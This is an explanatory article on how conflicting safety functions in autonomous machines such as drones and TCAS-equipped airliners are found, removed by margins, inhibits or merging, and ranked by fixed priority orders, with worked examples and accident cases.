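# When safety functions conflict in autonomous systems: setting priorities and handover rules

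## What it means for two safety functions to conflict

An autonomous system is a machine that carries out a task with little or no human control, such as a delivery drone, a driverless car or a ship without a crew. Its designers usually give it several safety functions, such as avoiding collisions, keeping the machine inside a permitted area and stopping it after a fault. Separate teams often build these functions, and each function acts on its own signal. When two functions act at once, their actions may be incompatible, so someone has to decide in advance what the machine will do.

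Suppose a drone is inspecting a power line near the edge of the area its operator may use when a light aircraft approaches. The drone's detect-and-avoid function, which senses other aircraft and steers clear of them, commands a hard right turn. But a gust has already carried the drone towards its boundary, and containment (the measures that keep an unmanned aircraft inside its authorised volume and the buffer around it) is cutting the motors to end the flight. The drone cannot turn without its motors. If containment takes priority, the drone falls, possibly through the path of the aircraft. If detect-and-avoid takes priority, the drone leaves its area and flies over people the operator's risk assessment did not cover.

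Two safety functions can conflict even when each meets its own specification. The UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), in *AMC1 to Article 11 Conducting a UK Specific Operation Risk Assessment*, requires emergency procedures before a drone crosses the outer edge of its volume, "regardless of other actions" by the crew (the wording before an amendment due on 1 October 2026). A containment function that cuts the motors in time has therefore done its job, and so has a detect-and-avoid function that orders a turn in time. Each can pass its tests alone, but the pair is still unsafe because neither specification covers the moment when both are active. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, a guide to hazard analysis, describe a general pattern in which accidents can come from unsafe interactions among components that have not failed and that satisfy their requirements. Regulators sometimes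 require both functions in the same rule. *RA2320 Issue 5*, a British military rule, calls for a way to keep a remotely piloted aircraft safely apart from others, by manoeuvre or by immediate termination in flight, while it stays inside the notified area. This requirement is reasonable, but the drone near the power line may be unable to meet it.

### From sensor to release

A *safety function* is designed to prevent or limit harm when a defined danger appears. Examples are automatic braking and a geofence, which is a virtual boundary that the machine must not cross. A safety function's *trigger* is the measured condition that makes it act or raise an alarm, such as a predicted miss distance below a set limit. Two active safety functions are in *conflict* when they require actions that the machine cannot both carry out, or when one action defeats the purpose of the other. An *arbiter* is the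 component that selects which safety function controls the machine while the system runs. A *fallback state* is the condition the machine enters when it cannot continue, such as a car stopping on the hard shoulder and staying there. The standard term for road vehicles is minimal risk condition. A *handover* transfers a decision or control from the automation to a human operator, or back.

A safety function responds to danger in a series of steps. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) describes these steps for run-time assurance, an architecture in which trusted monitors check a less trusted controller and switch to a recovery action near a safety limit. Sensor data first pass a validity check, and a monitor then compares them with a trigger threshold. If they exceed it, the monitor selects a recovery function, a switch gives that function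 control, and the machine manoeuvres until it is back within the threshold. The monitor may then return control to the normal controller.

The threshold lies inside a wider set of limits, which ASTM calls the predefined bounds, and the safety system has failed if the machine crosses those bounds. The gap between the two allows time to detect the problem, choose a recovery, start it, switch over and complete the manoeuvre. If a drone flying at 20 metres per second takes a second and a half to begin the manoeuvre, it has already used up 30 metres of the gap.

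The condition for releasing control needs as much care as the trigger for taking it. Automatic ground collision avoidance, in service on US Air Force F-16s, takes control from the pilot when impact with the ground is imminent and returns it once the aircraft is heading clear of nearby terrain. If the release condition is too close to the trigger, control switches back and forth between the safety function and the pilot or system it overrode. ASTM calls this chattering and tells designers to prevent it. One remedy is latching, which keeps a safety function in control until a release condition holds, even if its trigger has cleared. But a latched function may still be in control when another is triggered, so two dangers that appeared ten seconds apart can leave two functions active together. Some actions, such as opening a parachute for flight termination, an emergency measure that ends a flight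 at once, have no release because they cannot be reversed.

ASTM wrote its practice for a single run-time assurance system. The practice extends to several systems on one aircraft only if they do not compete to output the same data. The drone near the power line does not meet that condition, because its detect-and-avoid and containment functions both command the motors. To stay within the practice, a designer therefore has to combine both monitors in one system, where ASTM requires an arbiter that selects exactly one source of control at any moment.

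### Five kinds of conflict

Conflicts differ in what the two functions share, or in what one of them disturbs.

- Opposite commands to one actuator. In a NASA flight test that Ancel, Moore and colleagues describe in *Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities* (2024), a drone's software called for a hover because of a nearby virtual building and for an immediate landing because of a virtual crowd, and the autopilot could fly only one of the two.
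- An action that removes something the other function needs, such as power, height or time. When aircraft batteries malfunctioned in 2013, Leveson and Thomas report, the unit that powered the smoke-removal valves shut down as well, and the system could not clear the smoke.
- An action that creates the other function's danger. A drone that swerves around a tall mast can enter a no-fly zone; NASA included both a 600-foot obstacle and a no-fly zone in flight tests of conflicting monitors that began in May 2017.
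- Competition for one human's attention. Aircraft carry one terrain warning system and air traffic control has another, with separate databases; Deneufchâtel (2026), in *Danger of interactions between uncoordinated automated systems*, writes that their actions rarely contradict each other but that inconsistencies between them can cause confusion.
- Disagreement about which mode the system is in. After a soft touchdown in Moscow in 2012, the weight-on-wheels switches of a Tupolev did not activate, so the thrust reversers stayed shut as though the aircraft were airborne, while the pilots, who expected reverse thrust, raised engine power and accelerated into an embankment.

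The Tupolev's software contained an *inhibit*, a rule that blocks a safety function or one of its actions under stated conditions. The rule was sensible, because reversers that open in flight are dangerous. The problem was the measurement the software used to determine whether the aircraft was on the ground.

One incident can involve several kinds of conflict. When the drone is near the power line, the motor cut-off removes the thrust needed for the turn, and the turn brings the drone closer to the boundary. Comparing the commands that two functions send to the same actuator will reveal only opposite commands. To find lost power or a new danger, an engineer has to trace each action's effects on the rest of the machine and its surroundings. To find a disagreement about mode, the engineer has to check which mode each function is using and which mode each person believes is active, and which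 sensor that information comes from.

The NASA flight also shows how limited the resolution of a conflict can be. The software chose to land because a fixed table ranked landing above hovering, and the pilot took back control within seconds. This confirms that the table worked as written, but the tests were not meant to establish whether descending beside a building and over a crowd was the safer action. Ancel and colleagues had only begun to investigate coordination with a detect-and-avoid system, the pairing in the power-line example.

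### True and apparent dilemmas

When two safety functions issue incompatible commands, the conflict is a true dilemma only if every available action causes some harm. The dilemma is merely apparent if a third action would satisfy both functions or if one of the triggers is false.

*Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions through Adaptive Requirement Weakening* (Chu, Shedden and colleagues, 2023) uses two definitions of conflict. Under the looser one, which is used to detect possible conflicts, two functions conflict if their actions modify an overlapping part of the environment, such as a drone's direction of travel. The paper uses a much stricter definition to state the problem that its method solves. Under that definition, two functions conflict only if no possible continuation of the drone's record of states so far satisfies both functions' requirements.

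Their surveillance drone example shows how these definitions differ. A boundary function must bring the drone back to more than 20 metres from the edge of its map whenever it comes closer, and does so by commanding a velocity at right angles to the edge. An evasion function must keep the drone more than 10 metres from another drone that is chasing it, and commands a velocity away from the chaser. If the chaser comes from the interior, the two velocities point in opposite directions, which is a conflict under the loose definition. A diagonal course, inward and past the chaser, may still meet both requirements, in which case there is no conflict under the strict definition.

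Two safety functions can conflict under even the strict definition without creating a true dilemma, because the definition is about requirements, not harm. A drone 8 metres from its pursuer has broken the 10-metre rule but hit nothing. Chu and colleagues accept distances as small as 2 metres from both the pursuer and the boundary. A designer who finds that two requirements cannot both be met should next ask how much of each is margin. The dilemma is true only if some person or aircraft must still come to harm once those margins are used up.

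A drone cannot always escape a true dilemma by ending its flight. The *Alauda Airspeeder Mk II Safety Recommendation Document*, by British accident investigators, states that even a small unmanned aircraft falling from a few metres could kill someone it strikes. Whether the power-line case is a true dilemma therefore depends on the ground below. If the drone is over an empty field and clear of the other aircraft's path, cutting the motors sacrifices only the drone. Over a busy road, either cutting the motors or making the turn may kill someone.

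Most conflicts between safety functions are probably apparent rather than real. This inference rests on how engineers build triggers, not on a count of incidents. A trigger that allows for delay must fire before the danger is unavoidable, so when two functions become active there is usually still space to climb, slow down or turn the other way. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a single controller that uses this space to handle both limits at once. Triggers also fire when nothing is wrong. ASTM asks designers to set thresholds for an acceptable false alarm rate, which implies that some false alarms will occur. On the Mars Polar Lander, the legs produced a false touchdown signal as they deployed, and the software shut down the descent engines 40 metres above the surface. Slowing the descent did not really conflict with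 protecting a landed spacecraft, because the spacecraft had not landed. A common cause, meaning one event that sets off several triggers, can make functions activate together far more often than they would if the triggers were independent.

A conflict may be only apparent four seconds before a collision, because a third action would satisfy both safety functions, and become a true dilemma two seconds later, when that action is no longer possible. A machine that spends those seconds working out which kind of conflict it faces uses up the time it needs to take the third action. Its monitors may also lack the necessary data. For example, a boundary monitor that measures only position cannot be used to check whether a collision warning is false. If one of the actions is irreversible, a late correction is useless. The designer therefore has to separate true dilemmas from apparent ones before the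 machine runs, provide the third action where one exists, and decide what the machine does where none does.

A serious objection is that designers cannot foresee every combination. Chu and colleagues built their method for conflicts that are difficult to predict or resolve at design time, and it computes a compromise while the drone flies. But the user still has to specify the weakest acceptable version of each requirement beforehand. When no compromise exists within those bounds, the software simply picks one of the conflicting actions. The method therefore still depends on a design-time decision, but that decision is about how far each function may give way rather than which one prevails. Conflicts with no acceptable compromise still need a rule written in advance.

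### The order of work

A designer first finds the pairs of functions that can be active together and traces how each function's action affects the other. The designer then removes the conflicts that can be removed, for example by separating the thresholds at which the functions act. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) describes an aircraft with three monitors, one of them a human safety pilot. The automatic collision-avoidance and geofence monitor must work within the safety thresholds of the other two and is meant to act before they have to.

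Conflicts that remain after designers try to remove them need a priority order, a ranking fixed in advance that determines which safety function prevails. Ranking comes after removal because a designer who ranks first may let one function override another when the machine could have satisfied both. Ranking also requires designers to make their value judgements explicit. In its work on resilient autonomy, for example, NASA set out to define when safety should take priority over the mission, and when protecting human life should take priority over protecting the vehicle.

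The designer then builds the arbiter that applies the ranking, including its latching and release conditions. Next come handover rules that specify which decisions go to the operator, how long the operator has to respond, and what the machine does if the operator doesn't. Testing comes last and has to include triggers that arrive at the same time. Ancel and colleagues tested their software in two stages. In 61 flights it only logged the commands it would have given, and in another 54 the autopilot carried out its commands.

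## Finding the conflicts at design time and removing those that can be removed

Different teams usually document their safety functions separately, so the search for conflicts starts with putting them all in one list. Each row gives a function's trigger, its action, the actuator it uses, how long it stays in control and what releases it. The table below does this for a small delivery drone with six safety functions. It splits the containment function from the power-line example into a geofence that turns the drone back and a flight termination that cuts the motors if the drone keeps going. The durations are illustrative.

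| Safety function | Trigger | Action | Actuator | Time in control | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft avoidance | Predicted miss distance below a limit | Turn or descend | Motors | 10–30 seconds | Other aircraft is moving away |
| Terrain avoidance | Predicted clearance from ground or obstacle below a limit | Climb | Motors | 5–15 seconds | Path ahead is clear |
| Geofence | Predicted crossing of the boundary | Turn inwards | Motors | 5–20 seconds | Drone is back inside by a set distance |
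| Lost-link return | No command signal for 10 seconds | Climb to a set height and fly home | Motors | Up to 10 minutes | Signal returns and the operator accepts control |
| Low-battery landing | Remaining energy below a reserve | Fly to the nearest site and land | Motors | 1–3 minutes | None |
| Flight termination | Drone about to cross the outer edge of the buffer | Cut the motors | Motor power supply | Permanent | None |

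The last two columns determine how long one function can overlap with another, though designers can easily leave them out. The actuator column hardly helps in this case because every pair of functions shares an actuator. Five functions drive the same motors and the sixth removes their power, so the designer has to compare the functions' actions.

### Fifteen pairs and 57 combinations

Six functions make 15 pairs. A pair is compatible if the drone can carry out both actions at once. It is order-dependent if the drone can satisfy both functions by acting on one before the other. It is conflicting if acting on one function defeats the other in some foreseeable situations.

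| | Terrain avoidance | Geofence | Lost-link return | Low-battery landing | Flight termination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft avoidance | Conflicting: descend or climb | Conflicting: turn out or turn in | Order-dependent: avoid, then go home | Order-dependent: avoid, then land | Conflicting: no thrust to avoid |
| Terrain avoidance | | Compatible: climb while turning | Order-dependent: climb, then go home | Conflicting: landing means nearing the ground | Conflicting: no thrust to climb |
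| Geofence | | | Compatible: both head inwards | Conflicting: nearest site may lie outside | Order-dependent: turn back, cut power if that fails |
| Lost-link return | | | | Conflicting: home or nearest site | Order-dependent: cut power if the return fails |
| Low-battery landing | | | | | Order-dependent: cut power if the landing fails |

Seven pairs conflict, six depend on order and two are compatible. Some of these marks hold only under an assumption, which the designer should write next to the mark. The geofence and the lost-link return are compatible as long as the straight line home stays inside the boundary, which it may not in an L-shaped area. Terrain avoidance and the geofence are compatible as long as the permitted volume is taller than the obstacles in it. Moving the same drone to a new site can make a compatible pair conflict, even with no change to the software.

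More than two functions can be active together. Six functions can form 57 combinations of two or more (2⁶ − 1 − 6), of which only 15 are pairs, and a designer who settles every pair may still have an unsafe triple. For example, the drone avoids aircraft by turning or descending, because crewed traffic is normally above it. It can still turn if terrain avoidance rules out descending, and it can still descend if the geofence rules out turning. If all three functions are active, both actions are ruled out and the drone has no way to avoid the aircraft. The designer therefore needs to record which actions are still available after each pair is settled, and then check whether a third function removes them.

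### Unsafe commands from working parts

The matrix compares the functions' effects on the drone, so it can miss cases where one function lacks information it needs about another. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the method in Leveson and Thomas's handbook, is designed to find these cases. The analyst lists the losses to prevent and the hazards that lead to them, then draws a diagram of which controllers command which parts of the system. For every command in the diagram, the analyst asks when it would be unsafe to give it, withhold it, give it too early or too late, stop it too soon, or continue it too long.

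*STPA-driven Multilevel Runtime Monitoring for In-time Hazard Detection* (Gautham, Bakirtzis and colleagues, 2022) applies the method to a simplified model of automatic emergency braking. One loss is death or injury in a collision, and one hazard is a car travelling at an inappropriate speed. The braking controller brakes in three stages as an obstacle gets closer. It also sends a number from 1 to 3 to a separate speed controller, which uses it to decide whether to keep accelerating.

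One of the unsafe control actions in their analysis is a failure to update this number while the braking controller is active. Suppose the car is closing on a stopped lorry. The braking controller applies partial braking, but the speed controller still has the old number and keeps the throttle open, so the car approaches the lorry faster than the braking controller was designed for. The analyst next looks for causes, which Gautham and colleagues sort into bad input data, a flawed control algorithm and problems on the communication path, such as a delay. Finally, the analyst turns the unsafe action into a requirement that the braking controller update the number whenever it brakes and that the speed controller receive it before the next acceleration command.

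A fault tree could easily miss this conflict. An analyst builds one by starting with an unwanted event, such as a collision, and working down through the combinations of failures that could cause it. If the message arrives late but within its specified delay, no part has failed and there may be nothing to put in the tree. An experienced analyst can add an entry for "throttle open during braking", but has to think of it first, whereas the STPA questions lead to it directly. This comparison is based on how the two methods work. Gautham and colleagues tested monitors by injecting hazards into a simulated car and did not compare how many conflicts each method finds. Fault trees have the advantage of letting an analyst combine failure rates into the probability of an accident, so a designer has good reason to use both methods.

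The diagram can reveal conflicts before the analyst asks any questions. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, the study of a proposed formation flight with a collision-avoidance and geofence monitor, warns that two systems at the same level of the diagram may have no rule for reconciling contradictory commands. In that flight test, the ground station, the lead aircraft and the wingman could each stop the test. The engineers gave the safety pilot aboard the wingman the final say on flight safety.

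Designers also have to check every new safety function against all the existing ones, as research on feature interaction shows. Feature interaction became a well-known problem in telephone networks, where engineers kept adding features to existing exchanges. Call waiting tells a customer who is already on the phone that someone else is calling, and call forwarding on busy sends that second call to another number. Each works alone, but if a customer has both, the exchange needs a rule for which one applies. A seventh safety function on the drone would add six pairs and raise the number of combinations from 57 to 120.

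Functions can also interact through the physical world without sharing an actuator or exchanging messages. The brake and the throttle are separate actuators, but both change the car's speed. For this reason, Chu and colleagues' looser definition of conflict includes overlapping effects on the environment. The designer can add a column to the inventory for the physical quantity each function changes, such as height, heading or stored energy. This will flag many harmless pairs, but checking them on paper takes little effort.

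### What the machinery standards require

The international standards ISO 13849-1 (current edition ISO, 2023) and IEC 62061 (IEC, 2021) cover safety functions on industrial machines. Clause 5.2 of each covers the safety requirements specification, the document in which a designer sets out what each safety function must do. Earlier editions of both standards list the priority of functions that can be active at the same time and cause conflicting action among the items to specify. Designers should check the exact wording in the edition that applies to them, particularly since IEC amended its standard in 2024 and 2026.

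DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, notes that both standards are harmonised under the EU's Machinery Directive, so a manufacturer who follows them can presume conformity with the legal requirements they cover. IEC 62061 also applies to groups of machines working together, where conflicts between functions seem especially likely. A drone designer works under aviation rules instead, but can borrow the practice. In the example matrix, 13 of the 15 pairs need an entry in the specification, seven because they conflict and six because their order matters.

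A duty to specify priorities helps only with conflicts that someone has found. The specification should also record how the designer tried to remove each conflict before ranking the functions.

### How often two triggers coincide

A designer may be tempted to ignore a conflict because two rare triggers will almost never coincide. Suppose aircraft avoidance and the geofence each trigger 0.001 times per hour, or once in 1,000 hours, and each stays active for one minute. If the triggers are independent, the functions overlap only when the geofence triggers within a minute before or after aircraft avoidance does. That window is two minutes long, so the rate of overlap is

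0.001 × 0.001 × 2/60 ≈ 3.3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour,

or about 3 times in 100 million hours.

Now suppose that 5% of the triggers have a common cause that sets off both functions. The rate of overlap from that cause alone is

0.05 × 0.001 = 5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour,

or 5 times in 100,000 hours, which is 1,500 times higher. A fleet of 500 drones that each fly 1,000 hours a year would have a chance overlap about once in 60 years and a common-cause overlap about 25 times a year.

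The 5% is an assumption, and the true share depends on the design. But even if only one trigger in a thousand had a common cause, overlaps would still be 30 times more frequent than chance predicts. The trigger rates matter too. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for airliners, *Airworthiness Approval of Traffic Alert And Collision Avoidance Systems (TCAS II)* (2009), lets applicants assume that another aircraft could pose a threat once every 10 hours near airports and once every 200 hours en route. If the drone's avoidance function triggered every 10 hours, chance overlaps with the geofence would be 100 times more frequent, at 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. That is still a fifteenth of the common-cause rate if 5% of geofence triggers share a cause with avoidance.

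Loss of satellite navigation is a typical common cause. The geofence uses the drone's position to measure the distance to the boundary, terrain avoidance may use it to look up ground height, and aircraft avoidance may use it to calculate a miss distance. A sudden position error can therefore trigger all three. A failing power supply can trigger the low-battery landing and also shut down the radio, which triggers the lost-link return. Weather can also trigger several functions at once, as when a strong headwind drains the battery and pushes the drone towards its boundary.

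The formation-flight study supports the idea that shared causes are common. Its engineers collected 14 common cause scenarios in interviews, including loss of GPS, loss of communication, loss of sensing and icing, and matched each to the hazards it could produce. Nine of the 14 can lead both to a loss of separation from another aircraft and to a departure from the permitted airspace, the two hazards that aircraft avoidance and a geofence are supposed to prevent. The list doesn't include how often each scenario occurs, so it can't supply the percentage in the calculation. Designers can still use it as a guide to where to look, by adding each function's sensors and power supply to the inventory, imagining losing them one at a time, and noting which triggers fire together.

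One function can also trigger another directly, as when a turn away from an aircraft sets off the geofence. The designer should then estimate how many avoidance turns end near the boundary, because multiplying the two functions' activation rates as if they were independent would give a meaningless answer.

### Wider margins and earlier triggers

The simplest way to remove a conflict is to leave more space. If the drone normally stays well inside the geofence, it can turn away from an aircraft without reaching it. However, this buffer reduces the area available for normal flight. In a square with 1 km sides, a 100-metre buffer along every side leaves only 64% of the area. A later section covers how wide the buffer has to be.

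Operators under pressure tend to give up margins. On 29 January 2025, an airliner approaching Reagan National Airport in Washington collided with a US Army helicopter, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), controllers there had to keep helicopters and airliners at least 1.5 miles apart sideways or 500 feet apart vertically, unless the pilots agreed to keep clear of each other by sight. Controllers relied on that exception whenever the weather allowed, since always applying the standard minimum would probably have meant frequent holds for helicopters and aborted landings for airliners. The NTSB counted 348 encounters on two helicopter routes between January 2018 and February 2025 in which the aircraft came within 500 feet of each other.

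Earlier triggers give the system more time to respond. A drone that detects an aircraft 40 seconds away has more possible manoeuvres than one that detects it 15 seconds away, so it is more likely to find one that also satisfies the geofence. The Washington investigators simulated a traffic-alert system that uses position reports broadcast by aircraft. It would have alerted the airliner's crew 59 seconds before the collision, compared with about 20 seconds for the alert they received.

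But an earlier trigger relies on a longer prediction, so it fires more often when no action is needed. Air traffic controllers also have a conflict alert, and the NTSB cites a study of 607 alerts by Allendoerfer and colleagues (2007). Controllers at terminal facilities did not respond to 44% of them. When controllers did act, they had usually done so before the alert sounded. An estimated 81–87% of the alerts were nuisance alerts. In the 30 minutes before the Washington collision, the conflict alert was audible during 18 of the controller's transmissions. He responded to the final alert after about 6 seconds, partly because he was finishing a call to another helicopter. The NTSB warns that nuisance alerts can make controllers less responsive to the alerts that matter, though this case does not prove that they slowed him down.

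A nuisance activation of an automatic function is a real manoeuvre, so it can cause new conflicts. If earlier thresholds double both the trigger rates and the time each function stays active, chance overlaps become eight times more frequent. The designer should therefore move a trigger earlier only if the extra time makes another manoeuvre possible.

### Inhibits near the ground

An inhibit removes a conflict by blocking one of the two actions. A well-documented example is TCAS II, the collision-avoidance system on most airliners. Its resolution advisories tell pilots to climb, descend or otherwise adjust their vertical speed. At low height, descending conflicts with staying clear of the ground, so TCAS II inhibits instructions to descend.

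FAA's *Operational Use of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2024) lists the heights above the ground below which TCAS II stops giving certain alerts. Below 1,450 feet it does not tell pilots to descend faster, and below 1,100 feet it does not tell them to descend at all. Below 1,000 feet it gives no resolution advisories, and below 500 feet it stops announcing traffic aloud. Each threshold has a band of 100 feet on either side to keep alerts from switching rapidly on and off, so an aircraft loses all resolution advisories at 900 feet on the way down and regains them at 1,100 feet on the way up. TCAS II also stops giving resolution advisories during a stall, wind shear or "pull up" terrain warning and resumes 10 seconds after the warning ends, which is a simple form of latching.

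The inhibit at 1,100 feet prevents a conflict with the ground. The one at 1,000 feet, according to the NTSB, was a response to nuisance resolution advisories that aircraft waiting to take off were triggering in aircraft coming in to land. Many transponders can now report whether an aircraft is on the ground, so such advisories can be filtered out, but nobody adjusted the inhibit altitudes.

That second inhibit was active in the Washington collision. The airliner's crew received a traffic advisory about 20 seconds before impact, but they had been trained not to manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone. TCAS II gave no resolution advisory because the airliner was descending below 900 feet. The inhibit rightly blocked any instruction to descend, but it also blocked any instruction to climb, which would have taken the airliner away from the ground. The NTSB concluded that the system had worked as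 designed but was ineffective. It said the crew would probably have followed a resolution advisory, and that doing so might have prevented the collision.

*Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Wagner, 2026) presents the investigators' simulations of a newer system, ACAS Xa, in which lowering the inhibit altitude to 300 feet reduced the risk of a near collision by more than 90%. This is strong evidence that the old altitude increases the risk in encounters like this one. The right altitude also depends on how many unnecessary advisories pilots would receive during ordinary landings. The investigators therefore recommended that the FAA evaluate a lower altitude for future systems, according to FlightGlobal's *Collision inquiry seeks lower altitude threshold for inhibiting alerts*.

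Inhibits that are each reasonable alone can also combine to remove every escape manoeuvre, as in the drone's unsafe triple. Some aircraft cannot climb steeply enough in certain flap settings, so TCAS II can block climb advisories in those settings. In its 2009 guidance, the FAA warns designers that the system will then more often issue advisories to cross the other aircraft's altitude or to descend at low height. If the aircraft is already too low for descend advisories, the system may give no advisory.

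For this reason the FAA tells designers to keep inhibits narrow. If an aircraft needs the inhibit only at its maximum take-off flap setting and has no switch to detect that setting, the designer should install one. Using an existing switch that operates at a smaller flap angle would be cheaper, but it would block climb advisories when the aircraft could still climb. TCAS II can also fail to block a climb advisory when it should. It accepts only a limited number of inputs about aircraft performance, so it may order a climb that brings an aircraft close to a stall, for example after an engine failure.

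An inhibit is also only as reliable as the measurement it uses, as the Tupolev's crew found in Moscow. TCAS II uses a radio altimeter to measure height above the ground, and if the altimeter fails, the whole system goes into standby or fails. A designer who adds an inhibit should record which conflict it removes, which sensor it uses and what would make it unnecessary. For TCAS II, that last record would have given engineers a reason to review the inhibit altitude when transponders improved.

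### Separate actuators or a single function

Giving each function its own actuator removes a conflict only if the actuators have separate effects. Vertical and horizontal manoeuvres are often separate in this way, unlike a brake and a throttle, which both change speed. TCAS II commands only vertical manoeuvres, so pilots can usually follow a controller's instruction to turn without interfering with a later resolution advisory. Turning still reduces the lift available for climbing, however. The FAA tells pilots to stop turning if the turn keeps them from reaching the required vertical speed.

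A drone designer could likewise use turns only to stay inside the geofence, and vertical manoeuvres only to avoid aircraft and terrain. This would remove the conflict between aircraft avoidance and the geofence, but the drone could no longer turn away from an aircraft even when a turn was safest. Close to the ground, where it cannot descend, it might have no safe manoeuvre. Extra hardware has drawbacks too. A parachute with its own power supply makes flight termination less dangerous to people below, but it adds weight, and a drone under a parachute still cannot steer away from an aircraft.

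The remaining option is to merge two functions into one that takes both limits into account and chooses a single action. The planned formation flight does this for collision avoidance and the geofence. A merged function cannot issue contradictory commands, but a single fault in it can disable both protections. In the planned flight, the safety pilot is the backup for both. Merging also makes later changes more expensive. The FAA certifies the processor, transponder, antennas, control panels and displays of TCAS II as a single installed system, and changing any part number requires a new or follow-on approval.

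These methods can remove four of the drone's seven conflicts.

- Aircraft avoidance and terrain avoidance: an inhibit blocks descents below a set height, so the drone has to turn.
- Terrain avoidance and low-battery landing: an inhibit switches off terrain avoidance over a surveyed landing site. If the drone's position is wrong, it may descend onto an obstacle without protection.
- Geofence and low-battery landing: the drone stores only landing sites inside its boundary. Some of these will be farther away, so the landing has to start with more energy in reserve.
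- Lost-link return and low-battery landing: a single function compares the remaining energy with the distance home and chooses a site the drone can reach.

Aircraft avoidance can still conflict with the geofence and with flight termination, and terrain avoidance can still conflict with flight termination. Wider margins make these three conflicts less frequent, but a strong enough gust or a late enough detection can produce any of them. The unsafe triple also remains, because a drone that is low and close to its boundary can neither descend nor turn outwards. The designer has to decide which function takes priority in each of these cases.

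## Setting a fixed order of priority

The designer has to settle the drone's three remaining conflicts with a priority order. The drone can apply a fixed order almost instantly, and an assessor can check the order before the drone flies. But the designer has to write it without knowing the details of the emergency. Ranking by estimated consequences during operation, which a later section covers, uses those details but takes time and good data.

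### Five criteria that can disagree

A designer can rank two safety functions by several criteria.

- Severity: how many people could die or be injured if the function does not act.
- Time left: how long the machine has before the harm becomes unavoidable.
- Reversibility: whether anyone can undo the harm, and whether the machine can undo its own action.
- Reliability of the trigger: how often there is a real danger when the function becomes active.
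- Who bears the risk: the operator, people who agreed to take part, or people who happen to be nearby.

Suppose the drone is 4 seconds from its boundary, with a footpath on the other side, and 20 seconds from its closest approach to a light aircraft. With illustrative values, the criteria give the following results.

| Criterion | Aircraft avoidance | Geofence | Higher priority |
|---|---|---|---|
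| Severity | Two people aboard could die | One walker could be injured | Aircraft avoidance |
| Time left | 20 seconds | 4 seconds | Geofence |
| Reversibility | A collision is final | The drone can fly back inside | Aircraft avoidance |
| Reliability | Half the triggers are real | Nearly all are real | Geofence |
| Who bears the risk | People in the aircraft | People on the path | Unclear |

Ranking by severity puts avoiding the aircraft first, while ranking by time left puts turning inwards first. The designer can reconcile the two by checking whether the drone has time for both actions. If turning inwards takes 3 seconds and avoiding the aircraft takes another 8, the drone needs 11 seconds. If the aircraft is 20 seconds away, the drone should turn inwards first, even though crossing the boundary would do less harm than a collision. If the aircraft is only 9 seconds away, the drone can't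 do both, so it should avoid the aircraft and accept that it may cross the boundary.

The designer can write this as a fixed rule with one threshold. If the closest approach is more than 11 seconds plus a margin away, the system responds to the geofence first. Otherwise, aircraft avoidance takes priority. The time left determines the order of the two actions when there is time for both, and severity determines which to give up when there isn't.

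### Writing the order down

Aviation regulators now have detailed guidance on deriving a priority order for cockpit alerts. The US rule on warning lights that took effect in 1977 dealt with their colour, and the FAA later noted that it did not consider priority among alerts that occur together.

The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Considerations for Alerting* (2013) sets out the three classes of alert in the current rule. A warning needs the crew's immediate awareness and an immediate response. A caution needs immediate awareness and a later response, and an advisory needs awareness and perhaps a later response. The FAA's *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010) adds a fourth level at the top for time-critical warnings, such as those for wind shear and nearby ground. The order of priority therefore depends on how soon the crew must know and how soon they must act.

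Designers also have to rank alerts within each class and document their reasons. The FAA asks for analyses and tests showing that delaying or inhibiting an alert does not reduce safety. This requirement is the most useful part of the guidance for other machines, because it is harder to show that one function can wait than to explain why the other matters.

The drone's designer could write one entry for each ranked pair. Each entry would name the function that prevails, the phase of flight, the reason, and what the other function does in the meantime. It would also state how long the other function can wait and the evidence for that figure. If aircraft avoidance outranks the geofence, the evidence might be simulated encounters that show how far the drone travels beyond its boundary before it can turn back.

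The entry also needs a rule for interruptions. In a cockpit, a voice alert normally finishes before the next one starts, but a more urgent alert must interrupt it if waiting would delay the crew's response. The system may repeat the interrupted alert afterwards if the condition persists. If the interrupted alert matters for safe operation and the crew needs it immediately, the designer must provide the information another way, such as on a display.

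### Stall, wind shear, terrain and traffic

Under the FAA's 2024 guidance, airliner crews respond to a stall, wind shear or terrain warning before a TCAS II collision-avoidance instruction, but the guidance doesn't rank those three warnings. The FAA's *AC 25-23* (2000), on terrain warning systems, puts wind shear first, then terrain, then traffic, and leaves out stall. The usual argument for putting stall first is based on physics.

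A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift. The pilot recovers by lowering the nose, even close to the ground, because pulling up keeps the wing stalled and the aircraft sinks anyway. Every other escape manoeuvre depends on the wing's lift, including a TCAS II climb, which the FAA warns can reduce the stall margin of an aircraft banked more than 15 degrees.

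Wind shear is a sudden change in wind speed or direction. If a headwind becomes a tailwind, the aircraft loses airspeed and therefore lift, often when it is too low to recover by diving. Pilots trade some of their remaining speed for height, but only until they approach a stall, so the stall warning limits the wind-shear response. Pilots usually respond to both wind-shear and terrain warnings by climbing, so the two rarely conflict. The wind-shear warning probably ranks above the terrain warning because it means the aircraft is losing the speed it needs to climb.

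Terrain takes priority over traffic because another aircraft may turn or climb out of the way, and its crew may receive a matching instruction from their own TCAS II. TCAS II issues instructions about 25 seconds before the closest approach, and can do so even when the two aircraft are correctly separated. The collision it warns of might therefore never happen, but a pilot who obeys an instruction to descend into a hillside will crash.

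The FAA's detailed priority list has 21 places, and wind-shear alerts take four of them, ranked by how soon the crew must act. A warning that the aircraft is already in wind shear is first, and a warning of wind shear ahead is fifth, below three kinds of terrain "pull up" warning. The two wind-shear cautions are sixteenth and nineteenth.

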